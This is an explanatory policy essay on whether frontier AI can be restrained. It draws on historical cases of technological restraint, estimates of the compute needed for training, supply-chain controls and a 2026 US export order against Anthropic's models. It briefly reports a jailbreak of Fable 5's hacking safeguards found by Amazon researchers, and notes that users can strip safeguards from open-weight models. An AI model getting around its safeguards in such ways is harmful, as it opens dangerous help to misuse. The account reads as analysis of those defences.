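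The dates in the 1922 list also support inevitability less than its length suggests. Immanuel Kant proposed in 1755 that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, and Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed it in 1796. Gregor Mendel worked out basic rules of heredity in 1865, but other biologists ignored them until three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. The list credits a principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years apart. Ogburn noted that most of the wide gaps have special explanations, and many other entries are only months apart, but even a technology that is certain to arrive can arrive a generation late.

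A list of discoveries that several people made independently doesn't show how common such discoveries are, because it leaves out the ideas that only one person had. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that count all the ideas in a field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein structure they solve, separate teams had independently solved 2.9% of the structures. At the US patent office, disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of successful applications.

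Clancy then asked how long the world would wait if the first discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years is 54% to 67%. For important ideas he assumes a yearly chance of 10%, because more people work on problems they can see are important, and the chance that nobody succeeds in 20 years falls to 12%. Evidence supports a higher chance for important ideas, though not the exact figure of 10%. Papers on proteins whose structures several teams had solved received an average of 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

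Thousands of researchers recognize how important AI is, which is good evidence that somebody would eventually build more capable AI if today's leading developers stopped. But even if the chance of rediscovering a given advance were 10% a year, it would take nearly seven years for the chance that someone had rediscovered it to pass one half. The real delay could be seven years or seven months, depending on who else is working on the same thing now.

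Some inventions also arrive long after they become possible. The scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, a forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them, according to a passage by the writer Brian Potter that (Roughly) Daily reproduces. Kelly concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that to prove any invention inevitable, one would have to run history again and get the same result.

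### How competition selects technologies

Independent invention explains how a technology can appear without depending on any one inventor. In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a reason why societies might then be unable to refuse it. He proposed that military and economic competition forces societies onto particular technological paths, a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism.

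The mechanism resembles natural selection. Societies differ in the technologies they use and how they organise around those technologies, and some of these differences make a society richer or stronger in war. The stronger societies conquer their rivals, outgrow them or frighten them into copying. Eventually, the technologies that give power are everywhere, whether or not anyone likes living with them. Farming is a possible example. Many early farmers seem to have been shorter and sicker than the foragers around them, but farming fed more people on the same land, and farmers spread, displacing foragers.

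This is a better argument for inevitability than a list of inventions, because it explains why a society's wishes might not matter. It also fits AI well, since AI could bring both wealth and military power. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns seems to be an example of this mechanism. For about 250 years its rulers kept firearms under tight control, which they could do while the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

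However, Japan's example shows how long the process can take. Dafoe argued that competition may largely determine what happens across centuries and continents, while the choices of particular people and institutions determine much of what happens in one industry over ten years. Legislative debates about AI concern the smaller scale. Competitive pressure also weakens when a society can survive without a technology, for example because an ally protects it or because its rivals have agreed to do without it too.

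### Cases of restraint

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology or gave it up. He described some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The cases come from the public record and are not a random sample, and Maas said many still needed closer study.

Some of the cases are delays that nobody chose, such as that of the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up weaving. Others are deliberate decisions, as when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered "death dust" over an enemy. Edward Teller planned a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. In an AI case from the early 1990s, the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and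 moved the money to more practical computing.

The cases differ just as much in what they can show about a law.

| Case | Why it came late or stopped, according to Maas | How it bears on the arrival claim |
|---|---|---|
| Flying shuttle, introduced in 1733 after 5,000 years of weaving | Nobody had thought of it | A useful invention can come very late, but nobody was restraining it |
| Mechanised sawmills in England | Investors wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them | Even an imaginary law delayed a profitable technology in one country for centuries |
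| OGAS, an early Soviet computer network | A Soviet committee cancelled it | One country gave up the idea, and the internet arrived from another |
| Weather control for military use | Treaties ended the programmes of the Vietnam era | States agreed to give up a weapon, though one of doubtful value |
| Nuclear-powered cruise missiles | The United States worried about risks and its treaty commitments | The delay was long but perhaps not permanent, because Russia announced such a missile in 2018 |

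Maas concluded that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect if states simply pursued their interests, and better than people at the time often expected. His main point was that things other than scientific impossibility can stop a technology. Treaties, public pressure, bureaucratic quarrels and concern about risk have all stopped some, and laws can act on several of these. Maas did not claim that restraint would be easy for AI, or even desirable.

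### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. President Kennedy warned that month, in *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963), that without an agreement to end nuclear tests there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s could face as many as 25.

By 1975, at most seven states had nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, and India, which had tested a device but not yet built an arsenal. Today nine states have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs in secret and dismantled them around 1990. By Maas's count, states have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes. If nine of those led to today's arsenals,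 between 71% and 76% did not.

Several things made the difference, and historians still dispute their relative weight.

Fissile material was probably the most important technical obstacle to building a bomb. The basic physics has been public for decades, but a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium. Producing either takes large, expensive plants that other governments can often detect. Supplier countries could therefore restrict exports of the equipment, and inspectors had something physical to count.

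The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in August 1963 to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they were to have access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and later announced its withdrawal.

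American power was another major reason some countries did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could do without a bomb partly because the United States had promised to defend them. In the 1970s it also pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their security, to stop working towards one. In other countries, domestic politics mattered. Sweden dropped its plans after a long public debate, and Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry after civilians replaced their military governments.

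A sceptic can fairly call Kennedy's forecast a poor baseline. He was arguing for a test ban, which gave him a reason to emphasise the danger, and he had already campaigned on a missile gap that did not exist. Some of the countries he had in mind could have built a bomb but might never have wanted one. So the gap between 25 and nine does not measure what the treaties achieved. Programmes that states began and then ended are better evidence, because those states had shown some interest in having a bomb.

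The case is also evidence about the spread of a technology, not its first arrival. The first bomb was built in 1945, and every great power of the time that wanted one got one. Nobody has since persuaded any of the five largest nuclear powers to disarm. A policy that kept the number of owners down to nine offers little reassurance to someone who thinks a single dangerous AI system anywhere would be a catastrophe, but it is more encouraging for someone who worries that dozens of governments and companies will have such systems.

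It is also a problem for a simple version of Dafoe's mechanism. Nuclear weapons give enormous military power, yet more than 180 countries do without them, and competition has not eliminated Japan or Germany. Alliances and treaties have protected them from the pressure that was supposed to make them acquire the weapons.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Kennedy was trying to stop a technology from spreading, whereas a group of biologists in 1974 tried to slow one near its beginning. Biologists had recently learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

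In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off from two kinds of experiment:

1. giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or for toxins that such bacteria did not already carry;
2. joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

They asked for caution, but not a halt, with a wider class of experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria. The rest of molecular biology went on as before.

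The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should stay on hold. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines that set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities. The guidelines also required some experiments to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding. The institutes began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s, as evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than people had feared.

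Almost all researchers appear to have observed the moratorium, although nobody could have forced them to. Several conditions helped. Few laboratories had the skills, and most of those in America depended on the same funder. Nobody was yet selling a product. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic method, so the people asking for restraint were giving something up themselves. They asked for a short halt with an obvious next step. These conditions did not last long. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and by 1978 its scientists and their partners had made human insulin in bacteria.

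The moratorium shows that researchers can stop, work out precautions and start again without losing the benefits. It is not evidence that people can prevent an invention, because the technology still arrived. James Watson, who signed the letter, later called the moratorium a mistake because the feared disasters never came. Its defenders can answer that nobody knew this in 1974, and that the safeguards let researchers find out at little risk.

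The 2023 letter on AI called for a halt of about the same length, but the halt did not happen. Most of its signatories did not run the companies that would have had to stop. Amodei and Altman do run such companies, so the promises of September 2026 are closer to the biologists' letter in that respect, but their companies already have products and investors.

### What the record leaves out

Two selection effects distort this record, and they pull in opposite directions.

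Maas emphasises the first. People remember the weapons that exist and the arms-control treaties that failed, but technologies that nobody built are recorded briefly, if at all. Even when records exist, later readers tend to assume that the project could never have worked, because they have never seen it work. Both habits make restraint look rarer than it was. The 1922 list has a similar bias, because it could not include inventions that no one had made yet.

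The other effect makes restraint look more common than it was. A government that cancels a project because it costs too much may prefer to say that it acted on principle, and a historian looking for restraint may believe it. Nuclear-powered aircraft raised real fears about crashes, but they were also heavy and expensive, and long-range missiles made them less necessary. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in America partly to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine and better suited to touring. One reader of his essay objected that the batteries were too poor, though another disagreed. The two explanations are hard to separate, because touring drivers preferred petrol partly for its longer range. The electric car's failure in the market is also weak evidence about whether a government could have stopped a car that was selling well.

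Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to establish and that many projects ended because someone thought them unworkable, redundant or too costly. He finds only a few cases in which concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure seems to have been decisive. These cases are the strongest evidence against the claim that the technology would arrive anyway.

His collection can't be turned into a success rate, because nobody knows how many dangerous and feasible technologies there have been, or even how to count them. "Nuclear weapons" could be one technology or fifty. Restraint would be normal if people had held back from 160 of 200 such technologies, but rare if the total were 100,000. The collection does refute the claim that people never hold back from anything they could build, but it cannot show how likely they are to hold back next time.

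### Whether the lesson carries over to AI

Opponents of regulation have good reasons to think that AI will be harder to restrain than most of these technologies. The first is commercial. Maas noted in 2022 that states and companies found it easier to abandon projects that needed years of work before they produced anything useful. AI developers can sell each model to help pay for the next, and this is much more true now than it was then.

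*Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that governments often obstruct profitable industries. The United States closely regulates new drugs, housing and nuclear power, in many cases more than the supplement considers wise. The book argues for a ban on superintelligence, and the supplement says this ban could be narrow. People could keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars, and developers could go on building medical AI under supervision, while governments stopped work on more capable general systems.

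Nuclear power is the best example for people who argue that a technology can be stopped. No American reactor whose construction began after 1978 entered service until 2023. High costs and slower growth in demand for electricity contributed to the gap, along with regulation and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Meanwhile, France, South Korea and China kept building reactors. The example shows that a rich country can do without much of a valuable technology for 45 years, but not that one country's rules can keep the technology from everyone else.

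Military use is a more serious difficulty. The weapons that great powers have given up were mostly ones they could do without, such as weather control and radiological dust. They kept their nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly went on making biological weapons after signing the treaty against them. If governments come to see advanced AI as decisive in war, history gives little reason to expect any of them to give it up alone. The supplement argues that superintelligence would be useless as a weapon because it would kill its owners too. A government that believed this would have its own reason to stop, as in the game where each side holds back if it trusts the other to do so. But this argument would persuade only governments that accept this view of the danger, and it doesn't apply to less capable military AI.

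AI is also software, which makes its spread much harder to control than that of nuclear weapons. A country that steals the design of a bomb still has to make the plutonium, and it needs more for every further bomb. Someone who steals a finished AI model can copy it for almost nothing, although running it for many users still takes a lot of computing power. But somebody has to train a model before anyone can copy it, and regulators could limit training by controlling the chips it requires, somewhat as nuclear inspectors monitor fissile material. Better training methods could weaken that control by reducing the number of chips a developer needs.

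These differences are a strong argument against a permanent worldwide ban, a somewhat weaker one against a long pause, and a very weak one against requiring testing or disclosure. We cannot tell from history how long a pause could last, because no earlier technology was as profitable, as militarily promising and as easy to copy while depending on so few equipment suppliers.

### Using a historical comparison

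When someone cites an old technology for or against a rule on AI, these checks will usually show how much the comparison is worth.

1. Decide what the case is evidence about. The first appearance of a technology, its spread to other countries and the speed of its development are different things.
2. Check that people at the time could have built it and that somebody with enough money wanted it. Documents from the period are better evidence than later opinions.
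3. Find out why it stopped. If cost or a better alternative explains the decision, the case says little about law.
4. Measure the delay in years, and note whether it held in one country or everywhere.
5. Identify what made restraint possible, such as a scarce material, a single funder or a protective ally, and ask whether AI has an equivalent.
6. Look for the best case on the other side and judge it by the same standards.

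Suppose a senator says that nuclear weapons prove the world can control AI. The nuclear case is about the spread of weapons to more countries, and it passes the second check easily. Countries held back for mixed reasons, including treaties and outside pressure, and in most of them the delay has lasted more than 60 years. Their restraint depended heavily on limited access to fissile material, for which advanced chips are a partial equivalent, and on American protection. But the great powers all kept their bombs. The senator has a reasonable argument for limiting how many actors can train the most capable models, but a poor one for expecting the United States or China to give those models up.

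Some misuses of historical examples are easy to recognise. A speaker who lists only inventions that succeeded, or only projects that people cancelled, has chosen the answer in advance. A speaker who counts every delay as a failure because the technology eventually arrived has done the same, since a pause is meant to be temporary. Comparisons without dates are also suspect, because "they built it anyway" can mean the same day, as with the telephone, or 35 years later, as with Mendel's laws.

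## Finding out who could carry on if the leading developers were bound

History shows that people sometimes hold back, but it doesn't show who would take over if today's leading AI developers had to stop. Answering that means counting the organisations that could replace them, and the number depends on the capability in question. A great many organisations could now train a model as good as the best of 2020, but only a handful could match GPT-6 Astra.

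The first step is to estimate how much compute the capability takes. One can then convert that into chips, electricity and money, list the companies and governments that have enough of them, and cross off every actor that the proposed rule would bind. Whoever is left could carry on. The list needs redoing for later dates, because the cost of a given capability falls over time.

### What a frontier training run takes

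Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, the largest training run with a well-known public estimate. Developers now rarely disclose how many operations they use, and some newer models have probably used more. In the post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a commentator guesses 1.3 × 10^27 for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

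Epoch AI uses a simple formula to turn operations into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Suppose that H100s achieve 40% of their peak of about 10^15 operations a second and rent for $2 an hour each. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours, or nearly ten months on 10,000 chips, and cost about $140 million.

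| Training run | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American bills | 33,000 | $140 million |
| 5 × 10^26, the estimate for Grok 4 | 163,000 | $700 million |
| 1.3 × 10^27, the guess for Mythos 5 | 423,000 | $1.8 billion |

These figures are roughly right, though they could easily be off by a factor of two. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates that put the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's. A run like Grok 4's would also need some 180 megawatts, about as much as 140,000 American homes use, if its chips used power as efficiently as OpenAI's did at the end of 2025. Anyone who had to build the data centre first would pay far more. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s,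 so a site with the equivalent of 163,000 might cost $8 billion.

Developers also spend heavily on experiments to find out what works, so the final training run is only part of the cost. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion and estimates that at least $5.9 billion of it went to training, research and internal use.

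Skilled researchers are also scarce, and harder to count than chips. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Researchers can change employers much faster than anyone can build a data centre, so a pause in one country might send some of them abroad.

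### Who has the chips

Five American developers had the most compute at the end of 2025, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimates include chips used to serve customers as well as those used for research and training.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
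| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

That makes about 6.1 million in all. Chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) therefore concludes that the five probably used less than half. The other chips were used to select advertisements and videos for people's feeds, run smaller companies' models, or do other work for cloud customers. This helps the inevitability argument, since a newcomer could in principle use some of those chips for training.

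But most of the chips belong to companies subject to American law. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from a few cloud companies.

A pause that bound only the leading developers could help their replacements by freeing up chips. About half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training in 2025. If a pause left those chips idle, the cloud companies that own them would look for other customers, possibly foreign ones, unless the law covered them too.

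The main developers left unbound would be Chinese, and estimates of their compute differ largely because they count different things. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's compute, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts about 10% of the compute delivered since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), about 14% of the 20 million sold. About a million of the 2.8 million are rented abroad, and without them ChinaTalk's figure is also close to 10%.

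ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel. One of its readers replied that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. The reader seems right that delays matter less, at least where a company rents a whole cluster and trains inside it.

A training run the size of Grok 4's would use about 6% of those 2.8 million chips for three months. A Chinese developer could therefore carry on at that level if it could gather enough of them, but China's chips are spread among many companies and sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's six leading AI companies also earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

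Chinese developers have nonetheless stayed fairly close. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Outside those two countries, few could carry on. France's Mistral AI trains its own models. Many governments could afford to rent 33,000 chips for a 10^26 run, but most would have to rent them from American companies.

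### Who supplies the chips

Nearly everyone on the list depends on the same suppliers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes the supply chain. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. It prints them with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. The chips also need very fast memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 66% of the AI compute in use in late 2025.

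A newcomer can't get around these companies by designing its own chip. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory in 2025, by value, and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor.

China has a separate chip supply chain because American export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The share could be around 1% by 2028 if the controls last and keep Huawei from getting foreign memory, and if Chinese memory makers fail to catch up.

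Controlling the supply of new chips doesn't affect the millions already sold. Among leading chip designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. A developer cut off from new chips could keep training models for several years, though it would fall further behind rivals that had them.

### What lets more actors in

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so fewer and fewer companies can afford to stay at the frontier. Meanwhile, the capabilities already reached get cheaper, so more actors can afford them.

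**Better algorithms and data** reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress. One way to measure it is to pick a benchmark score and track how fast the least compute used to reach it falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of a roughly three- to fourfold reduction a year, one of them a guess by Amodei.

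More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI, the institute whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, looked specifically at developers catching up with an existing capability. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates sixtyfold a year using a weighted average across capability levels, but only about sixteenfold using the median.

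The tenfold guess is the most reasonable one, but it is unreliable. Few developers publish their training compute, and some train their models to do well on the benchmarks. Some methods also improve efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a developer has to test such methods at several scales to learn how much they help, which favours developers with plenty of chips.

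**Cheaper chips.** The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown about 30% a year, doubling every two and a half years. This matters much less than algorithmic progress, and shortages can temporarily cancel it. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

**Open-weight models.** Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't need to train one. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is wider on some tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for hacking skills, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found four to seven. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap across 17 benchmarks of four to six months when the questions were public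 and eight to ten when they were private. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can't prepare a model for questions they haven't seen.

Users can also strip out an open-weight model's safeguards. Within about a year of a frontier model's release, a model of similar ability has usually been small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models built from Alibaba's Qwen family. An American law could stop Meta from publishing a model's weights, but it could not stop Alibaba. However, Alibaba has lately shown signs of keeping more of its models closed.

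A developer can distil a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, when about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model. It concludes that distillation probably cuts the compute needed for broadly similar ability several-fold, but not tenfold. The savings on a narrow skill such as mathematics can be much larger.

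Distillation would have to make up for a roughly tenfold disadvantage in compute spending. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, combined. So distillation helps to explain why Chinese companies stay close to the leaders, but it is unlikely to put them ahead. It also weakens the claim that someone else will do it, because followers achieve today's short lags partly by copying leaders who keep advancing. If the leaders stopped, the followers would soon have nothing stronger to distil and fewer new methods to imitate, and reaching the next capability could take them much longer than four or seven months.

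**Training over many sites.** The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, which is easiest inside one building. Epoch AI expects that developers may spread runs over more clusters to keep scaling. This would let a company or government combine several modest data centres instead of finding hundreds of megawatts in one place, though the run would still need as much compute in total. It would help China in particular, because its chips are scattered. It is uncertain how well this would work for a frontier run if the developer had poor connections between sites.

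### A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations

Suppose a legislature requires a licence for any training run above 10^26 operations, because models trained with that much compute have just become able to help a novice make a biological weapon. The threshold stays fixed while the compute needed for that ability falls. If it falls by two-thirds each year, training a model with that ability takes about 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. The table compares that rate with Epoch AI's best guess and the two ends of its range, using the same rental price as before.

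| Yearly fall in compute needed | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10^25 ($35 million) | 1.3 × 10^25 ($18 million) |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 ($16 million) | 3.7 × 10^24 ($5 million) |
| Tenfold (best guess) | 10^24 ($1.4 million) | 10^23 ($140,000) |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10^22 ($56,000) | 8 × 10^20 ($1,100) |

At the start, large technology companies, well-funded AI developers and many governments could afford the $140 million run. Hundreds of companies could pay $16 million. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so at the threefold rate a run of that size would be enough after three years. At the tenfold rate, 325 H100s running for three months would be enough after two years, which a start-up, a university or a rich criminal group could afford. A year later the job would take 33 chips, and a well-off individual could pay for it.

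Those prices leave out staff, data and failed attempts, which could raise the total several times over. The bottom row is hard to believe, since it implies that one H100 could do in just over three weeks what 33,000 did in three months. Even the tenfold rate looks odd over long periods. It implies a millionfold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI's own author finds that suspicious given how similar the two models' designs are. Some of the measured gain also comes from distillation, which requires somebody to have trained the larger model already. But the threshold fails even at the twofold rate, because any progress brings the computation needed for the ability below 10^26 operations. The rate only affects how many people can train a model with that ability while staying under the threshold.

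If the threshold were lowered as the ability came to need less compute, it would soon cover far too many models. At the tenfold rate it would have to fall to 10^23 after three years, and at least 324 models had probably passed that level by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A threshold left at 10^26 would also cover more models over time. The same study projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. For the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

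A legislature could instead raise the threshold every year to keep pace with the largest training runs. That would keep the number of covered developers small, and it suits a rule about new and untested capabilities, but the rule would stop covering older capabilities even sooner and could miss some new ones too. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model.

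### Which rules can work through suppliers

Governments can enforce licences, tests, pacing and pauses for the largest training runs through a few suppliers. A developer that needs 100,000 chips has to rent them from a cloud company or make a very large purchase, and governments can require the cloud company or seller to check that the customer has permission. The United States can do this for most of the world's AI compute by regulating its own companies, and its allies host TSMC, ASML and two of the three main memory makers. The largest gap in these controls is China's existing chips and Huawei's output, and smuggling adds to it.

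This could last for several years. *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that China is unlikely to close much of the gap before 2028 or 2029, but its forecast for later years is much less certain. The arrangement would weaken sooner if governments loosened the export controls, if Huawei obtained better memory, or if someone found a way to train frontier models with far fewer chips.

Suppliers can do little about someone who copies an open-weight model, removes its safeguards or trains a small model for a narrow purpose, because the few chips needed are easy to buy second-hand or rent for a purpose that sounds harmless. Distillation is somewhat easier to detect, because a developer can watch for customers who collect answers in bulk, but only while it controls access to the model.

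Control through chips is therefore temporary for any particular capability. It may last only four to ten months if a follower openly releases a comparable model. If nobody does, the tenfold estimate implies that a few hundred chips will be enough after about two years, or perhaps longer if the leading developers have stopped finding efficiencies for others to copy. A government that wants to keep a dangerous ability rare for longer also has to restrict the release of model weights, which requires China's agreement for Chinese models.

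## What happened when governments gave AI companies orders

Governments could probably stop most large training runs through the companies that own and supply the chips, but none is known to have tried. But the United States has ordered a frontier developer to withdraw models from use, and California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that impose lasting duties on frontier developers. Opponents predicted that developers would leave, withhold products or ignore the rules, though there is now some evidence that they respond in other ways.

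### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards to block dangerous requests, including requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak.

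At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring the company to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

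The order relied on export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows it to inform a company that an export needs a licence because a foreign military-intelligence service might obtain the item. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order could cover Anthropic's foreign staff.

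Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. It complied even though its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

The government says it asked Anthropic to act before issuing the order. An official told Axios that the administration had failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks gave a similar account, saying Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). If these accounts are right, Anthropic turned down a request and then obeyed an order on the same subject within hours.

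The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic's technical staff met officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). He withdrew the rest of the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

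- look for security risks and deal with them before others find them;
- work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic also changed Fable 5 itself. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which in over 99% of cases blocks the technique Amazon had reported. However, the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

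### The request to OpenAI

Late in June the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. From 26 June only approved customers could use it. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

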